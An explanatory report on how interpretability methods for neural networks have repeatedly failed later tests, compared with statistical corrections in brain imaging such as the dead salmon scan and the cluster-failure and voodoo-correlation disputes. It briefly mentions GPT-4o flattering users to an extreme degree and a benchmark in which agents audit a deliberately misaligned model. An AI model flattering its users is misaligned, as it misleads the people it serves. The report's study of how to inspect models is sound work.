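# What the correction of other sciences suggests about the future of AI interpretability

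## Interpretability's corrections and the question they raise

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. The field exists because developers design a training process, and that process produces mechanisms they mostly do not understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies and universities, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

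Since 2018, researchers have also published tests of interpretability's own methods, and many of the methods have performed poorly. A deflation here means a later test showing that a published method or finding supports much less than its authors claimed. Brain imaging, genetics, psychology and laboratory biology had repeated deflations too. Some of those sciences became stronger, and some lines of work within them ended. Anyone deciding how much to rely on interpretability, or whether to fund it, has reason to ask which of these histories it resembles.

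### Networks and the methods for looking inside them

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple, repeated steps. Its basic unit is the neuron, which takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, for instance "if the sum is negative, output zero". The result for a given input is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer working on the output of earlier ones, and training adjusts the weights until the last layer's output is useful. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at each layer by a list of numbers, also called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them.

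Saliency maps, which come from work on image classifiers, colour each pixel according to how much it mattered to the network's classification. This is often estimated from how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. If the map for "dog" highlights the dog, it looks like an explanation.

Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A probe's high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

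To describe a neuron, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, look for what those inputs have in common and write a label such as "whiskers". Many neurons don't fit a single label. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

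The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network that rewrites an activation list x as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, which researchers hope stands for one concept, and each z gives the strength of that pattern in x. Almost all the z's are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the z's, so the SAE has to rebuild x from few parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of 73,728 entries and set between 80 and 320 of them to be active at a time. The training objective doesn't measure whether the patterns are meaningful. SAE research rests on the premise that a good reconstruction from few parts will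 find the concepts the model uses.

A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out one task. Researchers look for circuits by intervening on the network, most often with activation patching. They run the network on one input, copy an activation, insert it into a run on a different input and see whether the answer changes. If an activation copied from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower makes the model output Paris as the Colosseum's location, that activation probably carries the location. Subspace patching copies only some of the patterns within an activation. In causal abstraction, researchers start with a candidate algorithm, match its steps to parts of the network and use such swaps to check the match.

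Two newer tools produce output in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

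Sharkey and colleagues use the term "mechanistic interpretability" only for work on the mechanisms by which a network solves a whole class of problems. This includes work on neuron descriptions, SAEs and circuits. Saliency maps belong to an older line of research on single decisions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambitious hope of mechanistic interpretability as reading a network "the way we read a computer program".

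### The deflations from 2018 to 2026

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, collects most of the field's failures up to 2025. Its title refers to a dead salmon in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of emotion. The list below includes the failures from the paper and a few others.

- 2018: Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency maps depend on neither the network nor its training data.
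- 2018 to 2021: Probes scored well on randomised networks, and picked up information that networks hold but do not use.
- 2021: A neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, lost its apparent meaning when researchers changed the dataset.
- 2023: Subspace patching turned out to be capable of working through an alternate pathway, which gives an illusory explanation.
- 2023: Components that Google DeepMind had identified in its Chinchilla model performed worse after a slight change in the task's format.
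- 2025: SAEs produced seemingly meaningful features from random networks.
- 2025: SAEs lost to a simple baseline (a cheap existing method) at detecting harmful requests, and Google DeepMind gave them lower priority.
- 2025: Circuit searches returned many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.
- 2025: Causal abstraction found algorithms in random networks.
- February 2026: Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with randomly fixed parts score about as well as fully trained ones.
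- August 2026: Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and SAEs gave no help in predicting how a change of prompt would change a model's behaviour.
- October 2026: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are readable after all.

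Unlike the rest of the list, Cammarata's essay attacks the theory that justified SAEs, and if it is right, the field's prospects are better than most people thought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported a compatible result the next month. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The matter is not settled, as the title of The Information's article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reflects.

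The other entries follow a sequence that *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) had already described for saliency maps, in which researchers develop a method and later experiments cast doubt on its reliability. Often the people who built the tools also run those experiments. In May, natural-language autoencoders did well in an auditing benchmark, where they helped software agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Three months later, three of their inventors co-authored a test in which the autoencoders gave no help. For SAEs, whose first results on language models date from 2023, serious problems emerged after about two years.

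### How a study can find what is not there

A few statistical ideas explain several of these failures, and more of those in other sciences. An invented example illustrates them. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 1,000 neurons respond differently to favourable and hostile film reviews, and that 100 of them really do, each by half a standard deviation. The standard deviation is the usual spread of a neuron's activation from one review to the next, and the size of the difference, here one half, is called the effect size. For each neuron the researcher computes a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the neuron in fact responded the same way to both kinds of review. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a finding.

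The other 900 neurons make no distinction, but 5% of them, or 45, will pass the threshold by luck. This is the problem of multiple comparisons, in which chance findings grow with the number of tests. The share of findings that are false also depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. With 64 reviews of each kind, the power is 80%, so the researcher reports 80 true findings and 45 false ones, and about a third of the total are wrong. With 11 reviews of each kind, the power drops to roughly 20%, so the researcher reports 20 true findings and the same 45 false ones, and more than two thirds are wrong.

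Small samples also exaggerate effect sizes. With 11 reviews of each kind, a neuron gets a p-value below 0.05 only if its measured difference reaches 0.89 standard deviations, so even the real effects that pass this threshold appear at nearly twice their true size or more. A researcher who picks the neurons and measures their effect on the same reviews builds this exaggeration into the result, a mistake called circular analysis.

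One remedy is a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which here is 0.00005. This removes nearly all the false findings but also many of the true ones. Another remedy is direct replication, which repeats the same procedure on new data. If the researcher retests the 125 neurons from the larger study on 128 fresh reviews, about 64 of the 80 real ones pass again, along with two or so of the 45 false ones. One real effect in five still fails its retest, so a single failed replication proves little, but a large batch of failures is much harder to explain that way.

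Interpretability also has a problem that no statistical threshold can fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that correcting for multiple comparisons catches only the easy cases. In the harder ones, the effect is far larger than chance would produce, but a network with random weights gives one just as large. To catch these, researchers need a null test, in which they run the full analysis on material known to lack what they are looking for. A deeper problem is identifiability, which means that the available evidence supports only one explanation rather than fitting several incompatible ones equally well. The paper argues that most common interpretability questions lack it, and more data of the same kind would not help. However, unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers have complete access to the system, can intervene anywhere in it, and can create a random network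 for a null test with almost no effort.

### What it means to mature or to end

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. A family planning a new kitchen, for example, can check the builder's schedule against how long their neighbours' kitchens took. For interpretability, the natural reference class is sciences in which many published findings failed later tests. There are only a handful of these, so they support only rough estimates.

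The answer also depends on whether a case is an instrument, a research programme or a whole field. An instrument that fails might be one type of saliency map or one way of analysing a brain scan. A research programme, which can also fail, is a line of work built on shared core assumptions, such as the effort to decompose networks with SAEs, which assumes superposition. A field usually contains several programmes that disagree. Genetics shows why these should be kept separate. For years researchers chose single "candidate" genes on biological hunches and reported links to depression and other traits. Very large samples later failed to support the best-known links, and specialists largely gave up the approach while genetics as a whole flourished. A forecaster who correctly expected the candidate-gene programme to fail would have been badly wrong to extend that forecast to genetics.

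This report therefore uses "matured" for fields and "ended" for research programmes. A field has matured if, after correction, it produces findings that hold up in new data and support predictions or uses. Growth in papers, money or staff does not count. A research programme has ended if its central effect or method failed its decisive tests and specialists largely gave it up. Both conditions are necessary because researchers sometimes drop sound work when it goes out of fashion and sometimes pursue a failed effect for decades. Many cases will meet neither definition. SAEs, for example, have done badly in several tests, but Shone and Dunlap still listed them in November 2026 among the foundations of most current tools, so that programme has not ended.

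### Two readings of the record

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that these corrections count against the mechanistic approach itself. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they review feature visualisations (synthetic images that excite a chosen neuron), saliency maps, the BERT neuron, Chinchilla and SAEs, and conclude that none of the exciting results "have stood the test of time". They blame the assumption that a network reasons by specific processes a person could grasp. They see networks as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing molecules. They also argue that because a modern model's weights fill terabytes, an explanation short enough for a human to hold in mind must leave out most of what the model does, including the rare cases that are often the dangerous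 ones. They would put fewer resources into mechanistic work and instead study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped to develop.

The compression argument applies most strongly to the hope of explaining a whole network, because an account of one behaviour does not have to summarise terabytes. The diagnosis also does not fit every method on the list of deflated methods. Saliency maps never depended on the idea that a network breaks down into readable parts, so a flaw in that idea cannot be why they failed. The list also includes probes, which read patterns across many neurons.

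Three months later, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, made the opposing case in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Having watched neural networks go from a mocked dead end to the centre of AI, Potts thinks it wiser to judge interpretability "claim by claim" than to dismiss the area. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Potts also disputes that nothing useful has come of the work. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used an attribution method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, components of language models, led to better designs for another type of network. On safety Potts concedes a good deal and has no success story to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme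 degree, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, and as far as the public knows no interpretability method played a part.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes closer than Potts to saying that deflation is how young sciences improve. It argues that psychology and brain imaging responded to their false positives with better methods, and that interpretability, still at an early stage, can do the same. Together, the two form the hopeful reading, that a run of failed methods is normal in a science still learning to test its own claims.

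The largest laboratories have meanwhile changed course, and either side could cite the change as evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully decomposing networks to safety work expected to be useful within about 18 months. Hendrycks and Hiscott could call that a retreat. But Lindsey's reasons include a growing demand for interpretability, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

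Potts's historical examples are a skewed sample because they include only fields that eventually succeeded. Number theory, theoretical physics and neural networks were all unfashionable or seemed useless at first. Number theory's theorems were also true all along, whereas some published interpretability results failed when someone checked them. The relevant precedents are sciences where published results also failed, whether or not those sciences recovered.

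## Analyses run where there is nothing to find: brain scans and random networks

The closest parallel in another science to what has happened in interpretability is a correction in brain imaging. Researchers ran standard analyses on scans that contained no response and detected responses anyway. Interpretability researchers later did the same with untrained networks. In both fields, this kind of null test measures how permissive a method is, but people have often drawn broader conclusions from the results.

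### From a scan to a map

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, by tracking oxygen in the blood, which rises in a region a few seconds after its neurons become more active. The scanner divides the head into small boxes called voxels, often about three millimetres across, and takes a reading from each one about every two seconds. In a simple experiment, a volunteer looks at pictures for ten seconds, rests for twelve, and repeats this for several minutes. Software predicts the signal that a response to the pictures would produce, allowing for the delayed rise in oxygen, and tests how closely each voxel's readings follow it. In a group study, a second test checks whether the response holds on average across volunteers, or differs between two groups. The coloured patches on a published brain map mark the voxels that passed.

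The analysis runs a separate statistical test on each voxel. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a typical experiment may involve more than 100,000 voxels, and early studies usually counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. That threshold is 50 times stricter than the ordinary 0.05, but it still lets through as many as 100 voxels by chance.

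One standard correction, controlling the familywise error rate, sets the threshold so that a map with no real activity has only a 5% chance of containing any false findings. The other, controlling the false discovery rate, is more lenient because it allows some false findings but keeps their expected share of all reported findings at 5%. Many researchers used an informal rule instead, ignoring any voxel that was not in a clump of, say, ten. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* gives the rationale that two neighbouring voxels are less likely to both pass the threshold by chance than one is. But noise forms clumps too, because neighbouring voxels are not independent, especially after the software has blurred the images.

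### The dead salmon

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They compared readings taken during the photographs with readings taken during rest periods, using a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. With either of the standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no voxel passed, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

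In a fuller journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted how many published fMRI studies had made such a correction. In 2008 the share ranged from 60% to 75% across five journals, but was only 21% at one conference poster session. They were criticising the studies that skipped this step, which every major software package offered, rather than fMRI itself.

Many later accounts miss this. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) observe that people, mostly outside the field, keep citing the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, and that specialists often misquote it too. Taylor and colleagues blame the study's only figure, which shows the coloured clusters before correction, while the result after correction appears only in the text. The original data no longer exist, so they used a scan of another dead fish, shown a flashing checkerboard, and again found clusters before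 correction and none after. They also displayed the weaker signals that a threshold normally hides, which formed a noisy pattern unrelated to the fish's anatomy. A noise cluster can survive even a proper correction, and they argue that a reader who sees the surrounding pattern has a better chance of recognising the cluster as noise.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* slightly misdescribes the regions as "predictive of social emotions". The salmon study compared scans taken while photographs were shown with scans taken at rest, so even the false finding did not distinguish one emotion from another.

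### Resting brains and an invented task

The problem exposed by the salmon study was easy to fix, because the corrections already existed. It was harder to find out whether those corrections worked. Scanning is expensive, so for some 20 years statisticians had mostly checked their methods on simulated data, which do not reproduce the complicated noise in scans of living people. Public collections of scans eventually made a better check possible.

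Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, analysed scans of healthy people who had no task to do in the scanner as if they had been performing one. They invented a timetable of task and rest, drew random groups of people and ran the full analysis in the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. The timetable was unrelated to anything the volunteers did, so no group should have shown a response to it and no two groups should have differed. The researchers ran 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings, about three million in all. The familywise error rate, the share of analyses with any significant result, should have been 5%.

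The false positive rate was at or below 5% when the software tested voxels one at a time, but higher when it tested whole clusters, a popular method because it detects weaker effects. Cluster tests use one threshold to pick out the voxels that can belong to a cluster, and another to set the minimum cluster size. The software calculates that minimum so that a map of pure noise would contain a cluster that large only 5% of the time. With a first threshold of 0.01, false clusters turned up in as many as 70% of analyses. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, thought the typical figures more informative than the maximum, and put them at 20% to 40% for a first threshold of 0.01 and 5% to 15% for 0.001. The rates were higher under the homemade rule. In the preprint *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols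 and Knutsson (2015) combined a threshold of 0.001 with a minimum of ten voxels, and all but one of the tools found at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses.

This happened because the packages calculated the minimum size by assuming that noise in two voxels becomes less similar with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve. In the real scans, noise in distant voxels was more similar than the curve allows, so it formed bigger clumps than the theory predicted. The theory also wrongly assumed that noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain. A strict first threshold leaves only small clusters, for which the long-distance part of the curve matters less.

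A permutation test needs neither assumption. To compare two groups, it shuffles the group labels many times, records the largest cluster after each shuffle, and accepts a cluster in the real data only if it is larger than 95% of the recorded clusters. This kept the error rate at about 5%. A single group has no labels to shuffle, so the test randomly flips the signs of people's responses instead. The error rate for this version was sometimes too high, at up to 40%.

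Eklund and colleagues then overstated their own result. Their summary said that the findings "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was a rough count of the entire fMRI literature. The press repeated the claim and blamed a software bug. AFNI did have a 15-year-old bug, but Cox and colleagues, who maintain the package, found that it had added only about three to five percentage points to the error rate at the lenient threshold. Brown and Behrmann, in *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, thought the overstatement and the press coverage might have damaged cognitive neuroscience as a whole.

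In *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016), Nichols, one of the three authors, wrote that he regretted the 40,000 figure and calculated a better one. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data. Of those, 59% had corrected for multiple comparisons, 79% of the corrected ones had tested clusters, and 24% of the cluster studies had used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves roughly 3,500 papers. He also estimated that about 13,000 papers had made no correction at all, a bigger problem that the headlines had missed. The journal, PNAS, first declined to publish an erratum because it changed an interpretation rather than a fact, but later agreed. The corrected summary refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to "weakly significant" results.

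Other critics criticized the test itself. Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the cluster calculation is an approximation that holds only at high first thresholds, so its failure at 0.01 was well known. They also doubted that the resting scans were a true null. Every volunteer had the same invented timetable, so any fluctuation common to many scans, such as a drift while the scanner settles, could line up with it and produce a real group effect. When they compared two groups at a threshold of 0.001, with voxels close to their original size, they found acceptable error rates. Voxel size itself matters, and Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, objected that the original study had not examined it.

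Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, tested the objection about timetables by inventing new ones with two pretend tasks and longer rests. In one version, they gave each volunteer different timings. The error rates were about the same or slightly higher, so the shared timetable was not the cause. But Flandin and Friston had been partly right about the scans. In the single-group tests, many false clusters came from artefacts in the same place in many people's heads, especially around a large vein at the top of the brain. When Eklund and colleagues removed these artefacts and tested for changes in both directions, the permutation test's error rate was about 5% at all three scanning sites. FSL's standard cluster test was still too lenient on the cleaned data. A null test can mislead if the supposedly empty data contain a regular pattern.

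The error rates do not measure how many published brain maps are wrong. A rate of 30% means that about 30 of 100 studies of tasks with no effect on the brain would report something, but most experimenters choose tasks that they have reason to think do affect it. Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2017), in *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI*, applied a permutation method to data from real tasks. Nearly all the clusters from the standard analysis at 0.001 remained significant. At 0.01, only those with corrected p-values below 0.00001 did so consistently. By 2018, Eklund and colleagues had estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies used the worst setting. They advised readers to be most sceptical of uncorrected results and barely significant ones, and pointed out that a real but weak effect can lose its significance under a better method. Nobody can check most of the affected studies, because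 the researchers did not archive their data.

Practice has improved. Researchers can now run permutation tests with all three packages, and Yeung (2024), in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, cites an estimate that as few as 4.4% of task-based papers in 2017 reported only uncorrected results. Some papers still use uncorrected thresholds, though. Lieberman and Cunningham argued in 2009 that strict correction hides real effects and that later studies would weed out false positives. Yeung found 152 papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited them to justify a threshold. Only 30 used a threshold that Lieberman and Cunningham had recommended, while 78 used some other uncorrected threshold, mostly without explaining the choice.

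### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network is a cleaner null case than a resting brain. Its weights are random, so it has learned no concepts and cannot do the task the researcher wants to explain.

Adebayo and colleagues used this fact in 2018 to test saliency maps. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains the network's decision should change drastically as this happens. Gradient maps, the simplest kind, did change. Two popular refinements, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed and kept tracing the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. The test therefore separated usable saliency methods from unusable ones.

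Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes by randomising the labels and leaving the network unchanged. In their control tasks, each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. If a probe does nearly as well on this as on telling nouns from verbs, its noun-verb score may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. More complex probes memorised much better than simple ones, so Hewitt and Liang proposed reporting the gap between the two scores, which they called selectivity.

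Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, using a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They graded the resulting features with a common automated method, in which one language model describes a feature from the passages that activate it and another uses the description to predict where else it will be active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Text is full of patterns, and a random network still gives different activations to different words, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" even if the network has learned nothing about days. Features that are easy to describe score well under this method, whether or not the network acquired them in training.

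Heap's result could simply mean that the input text supplies the patterns. The 2026 result from Korznikov and colleagues is a more serious problem for SAEs. They randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model it was applied to, and their result implies that an SAE can score well without having learned its dictionary.

Methods that intervene on the network can also find algorithms that aren't there, although they should be safer because they test what activations do. Causal abstraction relies on a map from the network's activations to the steps of the candidate algorithm. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John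 gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The random models could not do the task, yet the method matched them to an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy, because the map itself had learned to do the task. Restricting the map to simple linear functions prevents this, but the result then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly.

Makelov and colleagues (2023) found a different fault, in subspace patching. Suppose an activation has two parts. The first is 0 when a sentence mentions Rome and 1 when it mentions Paris, but no later layer uses it. The second can affect the output, but it is 0 for both cities. A Paris sentence therefore gives (1, 0) and a Rome sentence gives (0, 0). A researcher copies only the position along the diagonal, the direction in which both parts rise together, from the Paris sentence into the Rome one. The Rome activation becomes (0.5,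 0.5). The output changes because the patch has activated the second part, which the network doesn't use for either original sentence. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal to represent the city.

In 2024 Wu, Geiger, Potts and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions that Makelov's group had seen in practice to how it had trained and evaluated its patches, though they credited its paper with moving the field forward. The dispute does not affect the arithmetic of the example, but it is still unclear how often real patches go wrong in this way and whether a researcher can always tell.

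### A test against random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns these separate checks into one general procedure. A researcher chooses a score for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then makes B random versions of the network, repeats the whole analysis on each and computes

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random versions that score at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random versions the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even that few can produce a significant result.

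The paper applies this to linear probes in three experiments, each with 100 random versions of the model. In the first, probes used the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether film reviews were favourable. They did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the random versions.

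The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since a word's identity often determines its part of speech and the random versions preserve much of that identity. But the test undermines the claim that those layers computed the grammar. Comparing a network with a random one, unlike comparing it with guessing, can separate what the network computed from what was already in its input.

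The third experiment gave a more encouraging result. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that language models hold a rough map of the world, because a probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. The paper repeated this test on Pythia-160m, a small open model. A probe could already account for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates using only the list of numbers that stands for each token before the first layer. When the researchers kept those lists and randomised all the later layers, the figure dropped to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model did better than that by a modest but statistically very clear margin, so the later layers do add something, although much of what the probe reads was already in the lists.

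The choice of null matters here, as it did with the resting scans. Randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything, while randomising all but the initial lists tests what the later layers contributed. Other nulls include shuffled labels and a copy of the network from partway through training.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Up to this point, interpretability's troubles look like those of brain imaging, where each null test led to a better procedure that anyone could switch on. The paper argues that the resemblance ends there. It distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

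- The result changes with the data, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple comparisons.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The measurement does not match the claim, as when a probe reads a concept from the activations and a researcher concludes that the network computes it.

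Standard statistics can deal with unstable results, and comparisons with random networks expose many of the mismatched claims. Neither helps much when several explanations fit the same evidence. This failure of identifiability is the deepest of the four, according to the paper.

The argument begins by treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network. A researcher has a set of questions, such as what the output would be with a certain component switched off, and a set of permitted explanations, each of which gives an answer to every question. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error

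L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L. If several tie, the method still returns one of them, and which one may depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. More data of the same kind would measure each L more precisely, but a tie would remain a tie. A multiple-comparison correction would not break it either. It removes explanations that fit by luck, whereas the tied ones all really do fit.

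The paper's minimal example is a network with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still right. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and because swapping them changes nothing in the network, no unbiased rule can choose between them.

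Further interventions settle the question. If X is 0 and the researcher forces any one component to 1, the real network outputs 1.

| Proposed circuit | Output correct in normal use? | Prediction when A is forced to 1 | Prediction when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | Only when X is 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| A alone | Yes | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| B alone | Yes | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
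| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Only the full circuit gives the correct answer to every question. A comparison with random networks would not have shown that "the circuit is A" is incomplete, because A and B both carry the input to the output.

Real networks have such backup routes, and sometimes when researchers disable one component, others compensate. The remedy is to test the network with more targeted interventions. The researcher in the example knew where the two routes were, but in a large network a backup may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that distinguish the routes is an unsolved problem. Probes and other methods that only observe are weak for a different reason. Many patterns fit the same observations, so it helps to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The paper infers its verdict on common interpretability tasks from the record of failures. The verdict is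 plausible, but the paper does not prove it for the methods used on large models, and it calls its own framework tentative.

Some researchers expect better methods to fix each fault as it appears, but the paper argues that most of the fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Realists hold that a network implements one true algorithm, but they too need evidence that singles it out. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but that rule fails in the example above, and it still left many incompatible circuits to choose from when researchers searched small networks exhaustively. Bordt and colleagues (2025) prefer to treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a network's behaviour. The paper accepts this for questions about what a network does, but not for claims that a particular component carries out a particular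 step, because those are claims about what would happen if someone changed that component.

Pragmatists would judge an explanation only by whether it helps with a concrete task. The paper treats this view sympathetically, but warns that a benchmark without a null can also produce false positives like the one from the dead salmon scan. The pragmatists' case is stronger than this reply allows, because tied explanations give the same answers to the questions used to compare them, and a user with no other questions can pick any of them. But on new inputs, explanations that agreed before can give completely different answers. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the behaviour investigators most want to predict is often behaviour they have not yet seen.

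## Choosing and testing on the same data: circular analysis

A null test exposes a method that reports findings in empty data. Circular analysis is the use of the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it, and it makes even real findings look stronger than they are. Brain imaging researchers had a heated dispute about this in 2009. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they label a neuron by the examples that activate it most strongly.

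### Sixteen people and ten thousand voxels

Suppose a researcher scans the brains of 16 people while they listen to angry voices and gives them an anxiety questionnaire. For each of 10,000 voxels, the researcher computes the correlation r between the voxel's response and the anxiety score across the 16 people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Suppose also that none of these voxels is related to anxiety.

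To get a p-value, the researcher converts each correlation into a test statistic, where n is the number of people:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 16 people, p < 0.01 requires a t of at least 2.98 in either direction, or an r of at least 0.62 in size. About 100 of the 10,000 voxels will pass this threshold by luck, and their correlations will average about 0.68 in size, mostly because of the threshold itself. A scatter plot of the chosen voxels will look convincing too, since the researcher chose them for having noise that lines up with the scores.

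Now suppose the researcher scans 32 people, chooses voxels using 16 of them and measures the correlations in the other 16. Chance correlations in the first group do not carry over to the second, so the new correlations scatter around zero, and only about one of the 100 voxels passes again. The split also recovers real correlations. If each voxel had a true correlation of 0.3, the chosen voxels would still all show at least 0.62 in the first group, but they would average about 0.3 in the second.

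Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the exaggeration worse. Dividing 0.05 by the 10,000 tests raises the smallest reportable correlation from 0.62 to about 0.89. Vul and Pashler (2012), in *Voodoo and circularity errors*, call this a bitter irony, because the researchers most careful about false findings get the most inflated numbers.

### The voodoo correlations

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from results that looked too good to be possible. One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in a region near the front of the brain and distress at being left out of a game. Another had reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech. Noise in the measurements should keep correlations well below this:

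observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Reliability here is how closely a measure's results agree when someone repeats the measurement. It seldom exceeds 0.8 for personality scales or about 0.7 for fMRI readings, so even if a personality trait and brain activity were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation should average just under 0.75.

The team collected 55 papers containing 274 significant correlations. The methods sections rarely explained how the researchers had obtained them, so the team emailed the researchers a short questionnaire to ask whether the reported figure came from one voxel or an average of several, how they had picked those voxels, and whether they had used the same data to pick the voxels and to calculate the figure. Researchers answered for 53 of the papers. In 28 of these, they had picked voxels because their activity correlated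 with the trait and then reported the correlation from the same scans.

Correlations from the other papers clustered around 0.6. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses, according to a count in the team's *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009).

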